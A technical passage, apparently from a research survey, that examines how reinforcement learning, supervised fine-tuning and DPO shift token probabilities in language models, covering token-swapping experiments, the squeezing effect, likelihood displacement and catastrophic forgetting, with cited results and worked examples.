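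DAPO sometimes overrode the base model where the base model had been confident, while SimpleRL mostly changed tokens at uncertain positions. The limit on updates seems to be one reason for the difference. In two DAPO runs on a 7-billion-parameter model, the run with the looser limit promoted more tokens that the base model had considered unlikely. The extent to which RLVR promotes such tokens therefore depends partly on a setting that developers choose.

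### Swapping tokens between the models

The Qwen team tested whether changes at so few positions matter much by having one model write an answer and swapping in the other model's token wherever their distributions differed by more than a set threshold. In the forward experiment, the base model wrote most of the answer, the trained model chose the token at each of those positions, and the base model continued from there. The reverse experiment switched the models' roles.

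The team also capped the number of swaps and raised the cap step by step to see how accuracy changed. The table gives the average number of swaps per answer needed to roughly match the other model's accuracy. These averages exclude cases where the second model picked the same token as the first.

| Trained model and test | Model writing most of the answer | Tokens swapped | Accuracy before and after |
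|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL, AIME 2024 | Base | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% → over 25% |
| SimpleRL, AIME 2024 | Trained | 29 (5.0%) | 25.5% → under 8.3% |
| DAPO, AIME 2024 | Base | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% → over 44% |
| DAPO, AIME 2024 | Trained | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% → under 8.5% |
| SimpleRL, AIME 2025 | Base | 13 (1.5%) | 5.3% → over 14% |
| SimpleRL, AIME 2025 | Trained | 31 (4.7%) | 12.7% → under 4% |
| DAPO, AIME 2025 | Base | 230 (6.5%) | 5.0% → over 33% |
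| DAPO, AIME 2025 | Trained | 181 (9.9%) | 32.0% → under 4.5% |

So a few per cent of the tokens accounted for practically all of the improvement. If the trained model chose those tokens, the base model could write the other 90% or more of the answer and do as well as the trained model. Conversely, substituting 29 of the base model's tokens was enough to erase SimpleRL's entire gain on AIME 2024. Most of these replacements looked sensible, and a reader might have considered the original token and its replacement interchangeable.

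Some of the collapse may come from the mixing itself, since switching between two models can interrupt a line of reasoning. On AIME 2025, the mixed answers were less accurate than the base model's own. Such interruptions can't explain the forward results, though, where mixing raised accuracy.

The experiment shows that the rare changes matter, but not that they need to involve tokens the base model considered unlikely. SimpleRL tripled the base model's score on AIME 2024 while promoting almost no tokens from the tail, so reordering likely candidates must have been enough. DAPO improved more and promoted more tail tokens, which the team suggests may have contributed, but the two models also differ in other ways. A direct test would replace DAPO's 25 or so tail tokens and keep its other changes.

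Another experiment gave extra weight in training to the tokens whose probabilities were changing most. Average accuracy on three competitions rose from 42.5% to 45.1%. Giving the extra weight to the tokens that were changing least raised it to 44.9%, so the results don't show a particular benefit from favouring the fast-changing tokens.

### Imitation shifts more tokens than reinforcement

When the Qwen team trained the same 32-billion-parameter base model with SFT, the resulting model diverged from the base at many more positions than the DAPO model did, and these were spread throughout the answer. It also promoted low-probability tokens more often.

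Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *The Imitation Game*, measured a similar contrast using Lin and colleagues' three groups. They turned programming problems into reasoning problems in everyday language and trained models on them with SFT or GRPO.

| Trained model | Subject | Ranked first by the starting model | Ranked second or third | Ranked lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat (Lin and colleagues) | Chat and safety | 77.7% | 14.5% | 7.8% |
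| SFT (Zhang and colleagues) | Reasoning and mathematics | 78.9% | 15.6% | 5.5% |
| GRPO (Zhang and colleagues) | Reasoning and mathematics | 95.1% | 4.8% | 0.2% |

The GRPO models matched or beat the SFT models on most averages, despite their much smaller shift. Qwen3-4B, for instance, rose from 64.2% on mathematics to 69.0% with GRPO and 65.0% with SFT. Many of the shifted words after SFT came from the wording of the tasks, such as "requested" and "allowed", while after GRPO they were more often words used in the reasoning, such as "count" and "sum".

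The comparison between SFT and GRPO is uneven. SFT ran for about 1,500 steps at five times GRPO's learning rate, while GRPO ran for 190 steps with a small KL penalty. The starting models also appear to have already been post-trained, so these ranks aren't strictly base-model ranks.

Even so, one would expect SFT to shift more tokens than GRPO here, because GRPO learns from on-policy data and these SFT runs used off-policy data. The Qwen team's SFT examples, for instance, came from a different model, DeepSeek-R1. SFT on a model's own answers might well shift far fewer tokens. If so, the source of the data would matter more than whether the model learns by imitation or from rewards.

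The low figures from RLVR shouldn't be applied to assistants in general. Chat models usually go through SFT as well, and the chat row in the table is much closer to the SFT row than to the GRPO row.

### What the counts leave out

These replay studies measure base ranks only in contexts that the trained model wrote. Suppose a model refuses a request with "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." Given "I'm sorry, but I", the base model will probably rank "can't" first. The count therefore includes a shifted token or two at the start and treats the rest as ordinary. Yet the base model might have refused this request only once in a thousand attempts. The low ranks later in the sentence show that the base model can predict how a refusal continues, but not that it tends to refuse.

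The forward swapping experiment partly avoids this problem because the base model wrote most of the context, and divergent positions were still a small minority. But that experiment used mathematics problems, which both models at least attempt to solve. No comparable experiment measures how often a base model and a chat model diverge once the base model has begun to comply with a harmful request.

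Rank counts also miss small changes that add up. *Sparse but Critical* proves that the KL divergence between two models over whole answers is the sum of the average divergences at each position. If the base model gives every token in a 1,000-token answer a probability of 0.9 and the trained model gives each one 0.99, every token ranks first in both models, so a rank count would show no change. Yet the log-probability of the whole answer rises by about 95 nats, compared with 9.1 nats from raising a single token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.9.

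Training often makes models more confident in this way, which also reduces the variety of their output. A low share of shifted tokens therefore doesn't imply a low total divergence. But the forward experiment kept the base model's behaviour where the differences were small, and accuracy still recovered. These small differences add to the KL divergence but seem to have contributed little to solving the problems.

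### Whether one rare token can open a path

These findings suggest that good behaviour can be unlikely under the base model and still be well supported by pretraining. A trained model may need to write only one token that was improbable under the base model, after which it can continue as the base model would. Lin and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B could fluently answer the question about the dog once it was given the opening words "Thank you for asking! The". In such a case, the trained model differs greatly from the base model at one position and very little afterwards.

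Cohen and colleagues' silent teacher worked the same way. A few improbable silences made all the later ones likely, so the mechanism can lead to bad behaviour as easily as to good behaviour.

In chat, the shifts that Lin and colleagues measured were largest at the start of a response and faded within a few tokens. Some results on mathematics look similar. The Qwen team found the highest average divergence near the beginning of an answer, with a smaller rise at the end. In *Think Outside the Policy*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) found that a model trained with GRPO returned to its starting model's likely tokens in roughly the last 40% of its solutions. They regard this as a failure to explore. Their method, which adds solutions the model wrote after seeing a worked example, kept more of the shift and raised a 1.7-billion-parameter model's average score from 48.4% to 52.5%.

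But one token is rarely enough in mathematics. In the forward swapping experiment, accuracy improved with the first few swaps and then kept rising gradually. Matching the trained model took between 13 and 280 swaps per answer. Divergent positions were also scattered throughout individual answers, although average divergence was highest at the start.

Reasoning models differ from base models even more often. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *What makes Reasoning Models Different?*, took solutions written by a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to produce long chains of reasoning, and ran them through several 1.5-billion-parameter models. The small base model's most likely token differed from the large model's at many early positions. The rate of disagreement fell to about 20%, then rose to around 30% and stayed there. Most disagreements were at the start of sentences, on words such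 as "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively". Within a sentence, the rate dropped from about 40% to 15% over the first few tokens.

The difference in size must explain some of this disagreement, but not all of it, because a 1.5-billion-parameter model with similar reasoning training agreed closely with the large one from the beginning. Each new sentence in these solutions is another point where the model can go off course and where the trained model has to choose again how to continue.

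A short refusal may need only one token that the base model found unlikely, but a long piece of work by an assistant probably needs many. The single-token account is therefore most plausible for behaviour that a model's first few words determine, and much less plausible for honesty or care that the model has to maintain over thousands of tokens.

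## What preference training does to low-probability tokens

To make an aligned answer more likely, training has to raise the probability of some tokens, and most methods also lower the probability of others. These changes have different side effects, which depend on token probabilities under the model being trained, usually the model after SFT rather than the base model.

### One step of training on three tokens

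The log-probability of a token k is its logit z(k) minus the logarithm of the softmax's denominator:

> ln p(k) = z(k) − ln( sum over all tokens j of e^z(j) )

To see how this depends on the logit of some token i, take the derivative. The first term contributes 1 if i is k itself and 0 otherwise. The second contributes e^z(i) divided by the sum, which is just p(i). So

> derivative of ln p(k) with respect to z(i) = (1 if i = k, otherwise 0) − p(i)

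A step that rewards token k raises its logit in proportion to 1 − p(k) and lowers every other token's logit in proportion to that token's probability. A step that penalizes token k does the reverse.

Suppose three tokens, A, B and C, have probabilities of 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01. The table shows how a single step of size 1 affects them. Real steps are far smaller, but their effects accumulate over thousands of steps.

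| Step | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.700 | 0.290 | 0.010 |
| Reward C | 0.588 | 0.367 | 0.045 |
| Penalize C | 0.783 | 0.215 | 0.002 |
| Penalize A | 0.566 | 0.423 | 0.011 |
| Reward B and penalize C | 0.469 | 0.528 | 0.002 |

### Rewarding a rare token

Because C is rare, rewarding it raises its logit by 0.99, almost the full step. The step also lowers A's logit by 0.70 and B's by 0.29. B therefore gains relative to A, and its probability rises by 0.077 even though it wasn't rewarded. Rewarding a rare token flattens the distribution, which also makes some unrewarded tokens more likely.

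In a real network the tokens also share parameters, so a large update for one token changes the probabilities of others. Yang and colleagues, who argue that low-probability tokens have too much influence on reinforcement learning, prove that the size of a token's gradient at any layer lies between two multiples of 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. They then measured the effect on other tokens while training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie.

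Researchers updated a network with GRPO using only tokens with a probability below 0.25. The probabilities of all tokens changed in much the same pattern as in a full update. Tokens with a probability above 0.75 changed more when the update excluded them than when it used only them. In a full update, slightly fewer than half of the tokens above 0.75 that GRPO was meant to reinforce became more likely.

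Yang and colleagues tried two remedies. The first multiplies each token's weight in training by αp + (1 − α), where p is the token's probability, so with α = 0.3 a very rare token counts for 70% as much as a near-certain one. The second updates the network on tokens with probability below 0.5 and then on the rest, so the later update may correct damage done by the earlier one. On the puzzles, the first remedy improved a 3-billion-parameter model's performance by 35.9% over plain GRPO, the second by 38.5%, and the two together by 46.2%. On mathematics the gains were much smaller, at most 1.3 percentage points on average.

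The rare tokens in these experiments are mostly far from the tail, and they include both tokens that GRPO was penalizing and tokens it was rewarding. The experiments show that improbable tokens cause large, imprecise updates, which is a reason to take smaller steps on them. They don't show that a behaviour built on such tokens is worse once the model has learned it.

### The squeezing effect

Penalizing C lowers its probability by only 0.008, because that probability was already near zero. It also lowers B's probability by 0.075, even though B was not penalized, and raises A's by 0.083.

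The step lowers C's logit by 0.99 and raises A's by 0.70 and B's by 0.29. Probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits, so B loses probability even though its logit rises, and nearly all of A's gain comes from B. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) named this the *squeezing effect*.

Ren (2025) develops the idea in a doctoral thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*. According to the thesis, penalizing a token always makes it less likely and always makes the most likely of the other tokens more likely. Usually, likely tokens gain probability and unlikely ones lose it. The effect is stronger when the distribution already has a sharp peak and when the penalized token was already improbable. In the example, penalizing A raises B's probability from 0.29 to 0.42 instead of lowering it.

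This matters most when training keeps penalizing answers the model would hardly ever give. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle both images and text, likewise traces squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected answers to which the model already gives low probability. It attributes the problem to the unregulated push against those answers, not to an inherent flaw in preference optimization.

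### What the DPO loss leaves open

DPO often penalizes such answers. For a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, its loss is

> loss = −ln σ( β × [ ln( trained(y⁺) / reference(y⁺) ) − ln( trained(y⁻) / reference(y⁻) ) ] )

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). The expression in square brackets is the *margin*, the change in the preferred answer's log-probability minus the change in the rejected answer's. The loss depends on nothing else. If both answers become less likely but the rejected one falls further, the margin grows and the loss falls.

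Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, measured this on Pythia-410M, a small open model, using a dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers. On average, DPO lowered the log-probability of rejected answers by 26.35 nats and of preferred answers by 11.90. A pair with exactly those changes has a margin of 14.45, so at β = 0.1 its loss drops from 0.69 to 0.21, even though the preferred answer has become nearly 150,000 times less likely.

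Squeezing is one explanation, but it needs an extra step. In the last row of the table, training rewards B and penalizes C at the same position, so the pushes on A cancel and B gains as intended. DPO always pairs a reward with a penalty, but the two answers share a context only until they first differ. After that, each penalty applies in a context where nothing offsets it.

Ren tested what this does over a whole training run, with models of 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters. During DPO, the probability of nearly every answer Ren tracked fell, including random strings of words that had never appeared in training, and it fell much faster than during SFT. Only the sequence made from the model's most likely token at each position kept gaining probability. Ren suggests that this concentration of probability is why models sometimes get stuck repeating the same phrases after too much DPO.

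### Likelihood displacement

Squeezing can't be the whole explanation, because preferred answers can lose probability even when the preferred and rejected answers are single tokens in the same context. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call any fall in the preferred answers' probability *likelihood displacement*. They studied it with prompts that contain a statement and ask the model whether it agrees. They trained each model with SFT on the preferred tokens, then with DPO on a single prompt. The table shows the largest fall during training, averaged over ten runs.

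| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of the preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Yes, Yeah, other spellings of "no" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

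Probability shifted to harmless variants of the preferred token when the preferred and rejected tokens had opposite meanings, but when their meanings were similar, much of it shifted to tokens that meant the opposite of the preferred one. For example, a model trained to say "No" rather than "Never" ended up saying "Yes".

Razin and colleagues explain this geometrically. Each token has a vector, and its logit is the inner product of that vector with the network's internal state. Training on a pair moves the state in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector, which raises the logit of every token whose vector points that way.

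As a simplified example, suppose the vectors have one dimension, with "Yes" at 1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −1.5. "No" minus "Never" is +0.5, which points towards "Yes". If the probabilities start at 0.85 for "No", 0.10 for "Yes" and 0.05 for "Never", moving the state by 3 in that direction changes them to 0.02, 0.98 and 0.0003 respectively. The pair's loss falls because "No" goes from 17 times as likely as "Never" to 76 times as likely.

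### When safety training reduces refusals

The same thing can happen to whole answers. Razin and colleagues tried to make two chat models refuse more unsafe requests. For each request, they sampled two answers from the model being trained, preferred refusals to non-refusals, and used a reward model to pick the winner when both answers refused or neither did. On the training prompts, DPO on these pairs lowered the refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. Refusal rates fell similarly on held-out prompts. Nothing in the training rewarded helpfulness, so a trade-off between safety and helpfulness doesn't explain the drop.

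In more than 70% of the preference pairs, both answers were refusals. Training on these pairs was like teaching the model to prefer "No" to "Never", and it shifted probability from refusals to compliant answers.

To predict which pairs will do this, the researchers derived the *centered hidden embedding similarity* (CHES) score:

> CHES = H⁺ · H⁻ − H⁺ · H⁺

H⁺ and H⁻ are the sums of the network's internal states over the preferred and rejected answers. The CHES score is high when H⁻ points in the same direction as H⁺. Three models were trained on sets of 512 pairs, taken from five points in a large preference dataset ranked by this score. In every model, a higher score meant a larger fall in the preferred answers' probability. With the lowest scores, the preferred answers became more likely, as they should. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other didn't predict the falls.

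In the refusal experiment, training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the drop in refusals. Adding an SFT term to the loss, which directly rewards the preferred answer, also prevented it, but filtering the pairs raised refusal rates more. The remedy here is better data, with pairs in which one answer refuses and the other doesn't.

### Why on-policy data helps

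In off-policy DPO, the rejected answer is a fixed text that may be very unlikely for the model, and training penalizes it again in every pass through the data. The penalty weakens as the margin between the preferred and rejected answers grows, regardless of how rare the rejected answer has become. With β = 0.1 and a margin of 14.45, the penalty still has 38% of its initial strength.

In on-policy reinforcement learning, by contrast, the trainer can penalize a token only when the model produces it. To find the average push on token i's logit, multiply the derivative for each possible sample by that sample's reward and its probability, then add them up. The result is

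> average push on z(i) = p(i) × (reward of i − average reward)

Suppose C is wrong and earns 0, while A and B are both right and earn 1. The average reward is 0.99, so the average push on C is 0.01 × (0 − 0.99), or about −0.01. A direct penalty on C would have pushed it by −0.99. After a step of size 1 with the average push, B falls only from 0.290 to 0.289, instead of to 0.215. (GRPO also rescales rewards within each group of answers, which changes the size of the push but not its direction.)

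This also resolves an apparent conflict with Yang and colleagues' finding. In on-policy training, a rare token causes a large update whenever it is sampled, but this happens so seldom that its average effect is small. The update from any single batch is therefore noisy.

B still loses a little probability to A, so on-policy sampling weakens squeezing without removing it, and it doesn't prevent displacement between similar answers. Razin and colleagues sampled their refusal data from the models themselves, and many pairs contained two refusals because the models already refused most requests. They sampled those answers once, before training, so the data became less on-policy as the model changed.

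### Teaching the rejected answers first

If squeezing is worst when the rejected answer is improbable, one remedy is to make that answer more probable before DPO. Ren and Sutherland ran SFT on both the preferred and rejected answers, then ran ordinary DPO. AI judges compared the resulting model with one trained the usual way.

| Epochs of DPO | Win rate, judged by ChatGPT | Win rate, judged by Claude |
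|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 47% |
| 2 | 65% | 52% |
| 4 | 69% | 60% |
| 6 | 67% | 54% |

Before DPO, the new model was slightly worse than the other, as expected, since it had learned to imitate rejected answers. After DPO, it was better. Ren warns against using this method when the rejected answers are dangerous, because DPO might not fully undo what SFT has taught.

Mouiche and Bahi got a less encouraging result on Pythia-410M. Teaching the model the rejected answers first did not reduce the fall in the log-probability of preferred answers, which was 12.2 nats with this step and 11.9 without it. The step did reduce the damage to unrelated answers, from 27.6 nats to 20.3.

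### Easing off once an answer is rare

Mouiche and Bahi's own method, Gate-DPO, multiplies the rejected answer's term in the loss by a gate between 0 and 1:

> gate = σ( 50 × (s − 0.10) )

where s is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the rejected answer's tokens. The gate is 0.99 when s is 0.20, 0.5 when s is 0.10, and below 0.01 when s is close to zero. Training therefore penalizes a rejected answer normally while it is fairly likely and mostly leaves it alone once it is rare. The table compares Gate-DPO with other methods on Pythia-410M. IPO aims for a fixed margin rather than an ever larger one, and Cal-DPO ties the size of each answer's change to a fixed target.

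| Method | Margin (nats) | Change in preferred answers | Change in unrelated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| SFT on both answers, then DPO | 8.86 | −12.20 | −20.27 |
| IPO | 8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | 7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| Gate-DPO | 8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |

Gate-DPO made the preferred answers more likely, as it did in all eight combinations of model and dataset that Mouiche and Bahi tried. Cal-DPO did nearly as well without a gate, so stopping the margin from growing indefinitely may account for much of the improvement. Squeezing also isn't universal, since ordinary DPO lowered the log-probability of preferred answers by only 0.06 nats on LLaMA-7B with the same dataset.

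Better-behaved probabilities don't guarantee better answers. AI judges preferred the gated models' answers 52.0 to 68.7% of the time, but on only 30 prompts.

### Squeezing in reinforcement learning

Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *SPS* that squeezing also limits on-policy reinforcement learning by concentrating probability on solutions that are already likely under the model. Their method alternates GRPO with short phases that train the model to imitate some of its own sampled answers, mainly low-probability ones, including wrong answers. This resembles Ren and Sutherland's extra SFT, but it repeats during training and needs no outside data.

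The experiment measured variety by giving two Qwen2.5-Math models 128 attempts at each problem and counting the problems solved at least once. The table shows the models' scores averaged over five competition benchmarks of 30 problems each.

| Model size | Training questions | Before training | GRPO | SPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 3,000 | 40.0% | 36.7% | 42.0% |
| 1.5B | 5,000 | 40.0% | 36.0% | 45.3% |
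| 1.5B | 10,000 | 40.0% | 37.3% | 45.3% |
| 7B | 3,000 | 34.7% | 48.0% | 50.0% |
| 7B | 5,000 | 34.7% | 50.7% | 48.7% |
| 7B | 10,000 | 34.7% | 47.3% | 51.3% |

SPS beat GRPO in five of the six settings. On the smaller model, GRPO left fewer problems within reach than before training, as the squeezing account predicts, and SPS reversed this. But on the larger model, GRPO brought many more problems within reach, so squeezing can't have been the main influence there. In the one setting where SPS lost to GRPO, the larger model's average accuracy on a single attempt was 5.6% with SPS and 8.7% with GRPO.

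### What penalties are good for

*Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) presents evidence against dropping the penalties altogether, which these results might suggest doing. Wang, Wang and colleagues also object to explaining a whole training run by what happens in a single step, since rewards and penalties interact as the model changes.

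They recorded the finished model's answers to held-out prompts, then returned to earlier checkpoints and calculated whether the next update would make those answers more or less likely. Because the gradient is the sum of a part from the rewards and a part from the penalties, they could calculate the effect of each separately.

With DPO, the rewards accounted for most of the model's movement towards its final answers on prompts like those in the training data. On prompts from a different dataset, the rewards initially moved the model towards its final answers and the penalties moved it away. Later in training, both effects reversed.

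Wang and colleagues tested whether a component that pulls away is harmful interference or a useful restraint. They removed the penalties early in one run and the rewards late in another, when each was pulling away. Both changes lowered the model's win rate, so the restraint was useful. The penalties' later role may also help explain how DPO affects prompts unlike its training data.

In PPO and GRPO, two on-policy methods, the penalties opposed the rewards throughout training. Wang and colleagues think this keeps the model exploring instead of settling on its current best answers. Their measurements are compatible with that, but they didn't test whether the alternatives it explored were any better. Huo and colleagues, by contrast, argue that penalties reduce exploration. Both accounts could be true if penalizing a likely wrong answer increases exploration and penalizing an unlikely one reduces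 it, as in the three-token example.

Wang and colleagues used their findings to vary the strength of rewards and penalties during training. The modified methods outperformed the standard ones on chat, reasoning and tool use. Their version of DPO begins with rewards alone, at double strength, and gradually shifts to penalties. This seems to conflict with their result that removing early penalties does harm, unless the stronger rewards make up for it.

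### Which side effects come from which operation

Boosting a rare token produces large updates that disturb other tokens and spread probability more widely. These updates can strengthen tokens that nobody meant to reward, and if the rare token was noise, they strengthen that too. Smaller steps and better filtering reduce these problems.

Penalising a rare token concentrates probability on the tokens the model already favours. This makes outputs less varied, suppresses unrelated answers and can make the preferred answer less likely. It also makes useful rare tokens rarer, as the work on reasoning sparks found. Weakening the penalty once the rejected answer is rare reduces these problems, as does sampling answers from the current model. Penalties can also cause displacement between similar answers, even when neither is rare. The remedy for that is to train on pairs that differ in the respect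 that matters.

When DPO makes a good answer less likely, the drop comes from what training did to the rejected answer, so it is usually not evidence that the good answer was too improbable to learn.

Whether penalizing a bad answer helps the good one depends on the good answer's starting probability. Suppose training penalizes a rare bad answer in a context where the model can also refuse or comply. If refusal starts at 0.70 and compliance at 0.29, the penalty makes refusal more likely. If refusal starts at 0.29 and compliance at 0.70, the same penalty lowers refusal to 0.215 and makes compliance more likely. A developer who wants an unlikely behaviour therefore has reason to raise its probability directly first, through demonstrations or rewards, and to penalize the alternatives once it has become the most likely answer.

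## Whether competence carries over when training moves away from the base model

Training on demonstrations can make an unlikely behaviour the normal response, but the same updates change the rest of the network. The model may lose other abilities, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. It may also perform the new behaviour badly, because the knowledge and skill it gained in pretraining don't support it. Separate experiments address these two risks, and most use mathematics and other tasks with checkable answers rather than tests of alignment.

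### How far a model moves and how much it forgets

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared the forgetting caused by SFT and by reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and using software tools, and trained a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model to pick up a can. To measure forgetting, they tested the language model on six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge and programming, and the robot on opening and closing drawers. The reinforcement learning rewarded only success and had no KL penalty. For mathematics and chemistry, the SFT examples came from stronger models.

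How much a model forgets under either method depends on settings such as the learning rate, so the researchers trained dozens of models and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between learning the new skill and keeping old ones. With reinforcement learning, scores on the old benchmarks hardly changed as the new skill improved. SFT produced similar gains only with substantial losses elsewhere, and the difference between the methods was greatest in mathematics. Larger Qwen models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, showed the same trade-off when trained on chemistry with SFT.

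Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting under either method. The best was a KL divergence measured on prompts from the new task:

> KL(starting model ‖ trained model)

The main test used an image network small enough to train hundreds of times. The network first learned to tell odd from even handwritten digits and to recognize items of clothing, and was then trained further on the digits alone. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image, so many different sets of predictions could score perfectly. A quadratic curve in the KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing, while the total change in its weights explained 34%. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

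One experiment suggests that how much a network forgets depends more on the final distribution than on the training method. The researchers calculated which perfectly accurate labels were closest to the image network's original predictions and ran SFT on those. The network forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning.

On-policy reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the starting model because it selects among the model's own answers. Of all the distributions that contain only successful answers, the one produced by keeping the model's own successes has the smallest KL divergence from the starting model. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealized conditions, reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward converges to the closest solution the network can represent. Supervised fine-tuning on answers from another person or model teaches the wording of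 those answers too, whether or not it matters for success.

This KL divergence runs in the opposite direction from the RLHF penalty. It averages over the starting model's answers, so it mostly measures how much probability training has taken away from them and is much less sensitive to how rare the new answers were. The table shows both directions for a choice between two tokens.

| Token raised to 0.9 from | KL(trained ‖ starting), as in RLHF | KL(starting ‖ trained), as in *RL's Razor* |
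|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.1 nats | 1.4 nats |
| 0.0001 | 8.0 nats | 2.3 nats |
| One in a trillion | 24.5 nats | 2.3 nats |

If rarity itself caused forgetting, the RLHF direction should predict forgetting better. It did slightly worse on the image network, with an R² of 0.93, though the difference is too small to support a firm conclusion.

### A weaker correlation

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) found the same contrast between SFT and reinforcement learning but a weaker link with KL. The researchers trained four Llama and Qwen chat models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on following instructions, on general knowledge, and on Countdown, a puzzle of combining given numbers to reach a target. They measured forgetting on the tasks a model hadn't trained on, plus competition mathematics and two safety tests. The table shows the percentage points the two larger models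 gained on the new task and lost on the others. A negative loss is an improvement.

| Model and new task | SFT: gained | SFT: lost elsewhere | GRPO: gained | GRPO: lost elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
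| Qwen-2.5-7B, knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

The correlation between KL and forgetting was 0.52, but in four of the six comparisons between two kinds of SFT, the version with the larger KL forgot less. One kind used answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and the other used the model's own correct answers, sampled before training.

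The figures 0.96 and 0.52 are different statistics. A correlation of 0.52 means that a straight line explains 27% of the variation, so the nearest comparison for language models is 0.27 against 0.71, and the 0.71 comes from a curve, which can fit data more closely than a straight line. Chen and colleagues also had far fewer data points, from two small models, three methods and three tasks, and they estimated each KL from 100 examples.

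Pooling the tasks seems to explain much of the remaining gap. SFT on Countdown produced KL values between about 800 and 1,250, while no model trained on knowledge questions exceeded 50. The correlation between KL and forgetting, calculated separately for each task from the published figures, is 0.75 for instructions and 0.90 for each of the other two. Each task has only six points, and the GRPO models, which have low KL and little forgetting, account for much of the correlation. Still, KL appears to predict forgetting fairly well among models trained on the same task, but poorly between tasks. A small Llama model trained on Countdown with GRPO reached a KL of 71 and lost nothing, while a small Qwen model trained on knowledge questions using its own earlier answers reached a KL of only 3 and lost 14 points elsewhere.

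Chen and colleagues instead attribute reinforcement learning's low forgetting to on-policy data. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO made little difference to forgetting in most settings, and a simpler reinforcement learning method also caused little forgetting. SFT on the model's own correct answers limited forgetting nearly as well if the researchers sampled new answers at the start of every pass through the data. But in a simulation with bell curves in place of a language model, reinforcement learning also began to cause forgetting when the new task was far enough from the starting distribution.

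### Tokens the model confidently rejects

*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (Diao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the unlikely tokens in SFT examples do the most damage where the model is nearly certain of a different token, which the paper calls a *confident conflict*. In the paper's illustration, the model expects "ball" and the training example has "truncated icosahedron".

Suppose the example's token has a probability of 0.01. If the model is uncertain and its most likely token has a probability of only 0.05, the example's token needs to gain 1.6 nats relative to it to become equally likely, compared with 4.6 nats if the most likely token has a probability of 0.98.

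Diao and colleagues ran SFT on mathematics while skipping tokens that were in the lowest 15% for both probability and entropy. This nearly eliminated forgetting. A cruder version, which skipped the 15% of tokens with the lowest entropy regardless of their probability, also prevented forgetting but lowered Qwen3-4B's mathematics score from 68.3 to 65.6. Some of the skipped tokens were evidently needed to learn the task.

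Their method therefore keeps every token but multiplies its weight by the entropy at that position, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. In the example where the most likely token has probability 0.98, the conflicting token would count for about 4% of its usual weight. The table compares this method with ordinary SFT, SFT with a KL penalty, and a method that weights tokens by their probability alone. Each cell gives the mathematics score, with the change in the average general score in brackets.

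| Starting model | SFT | With KL penalty | Weighted by probability | Weighted by entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 69.4 (−4.6) | 69.0 (−1.5) | 63.5 (−3.0) | 69.3 (−1.0) |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 66.5 (−3.2) | 53.6 (−3.9) | 55.3 (−4.1) | 65.5 (−1.1) |
| GLM4-9B | 40.1 (−6.0) | 36.7 (−6.1) | 36.4 (−8.4) | 39.4 (−3.9) |

Weighting by entropy reduced forgetting in all three models with little loss in mathematics. The KL penalty clearly helped only the smallest model, and on the 32-billion-parameter model it removed more than half of the gain in mathematics. Weighting by probability, which gives less weight to rare tokens wherever they occur, reduced forgetting in the smallest model but worsened it in the other two.

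### Distance or rarity

Among models trained on the same task, distance from the starting model predicts lost competence better than the use of rare tokens. Chen and colleagues used SFT to train models on their own earlier answers, which contained rare tokens only as often as the models had produced them, yet one small Llama model lost 35 points on other tasks. Forgetting therefore doesn't require rare tokens. Diao and colleagues' comparison shows that giving all rare tokens less weight in training doesn't reliably prevent it, either.

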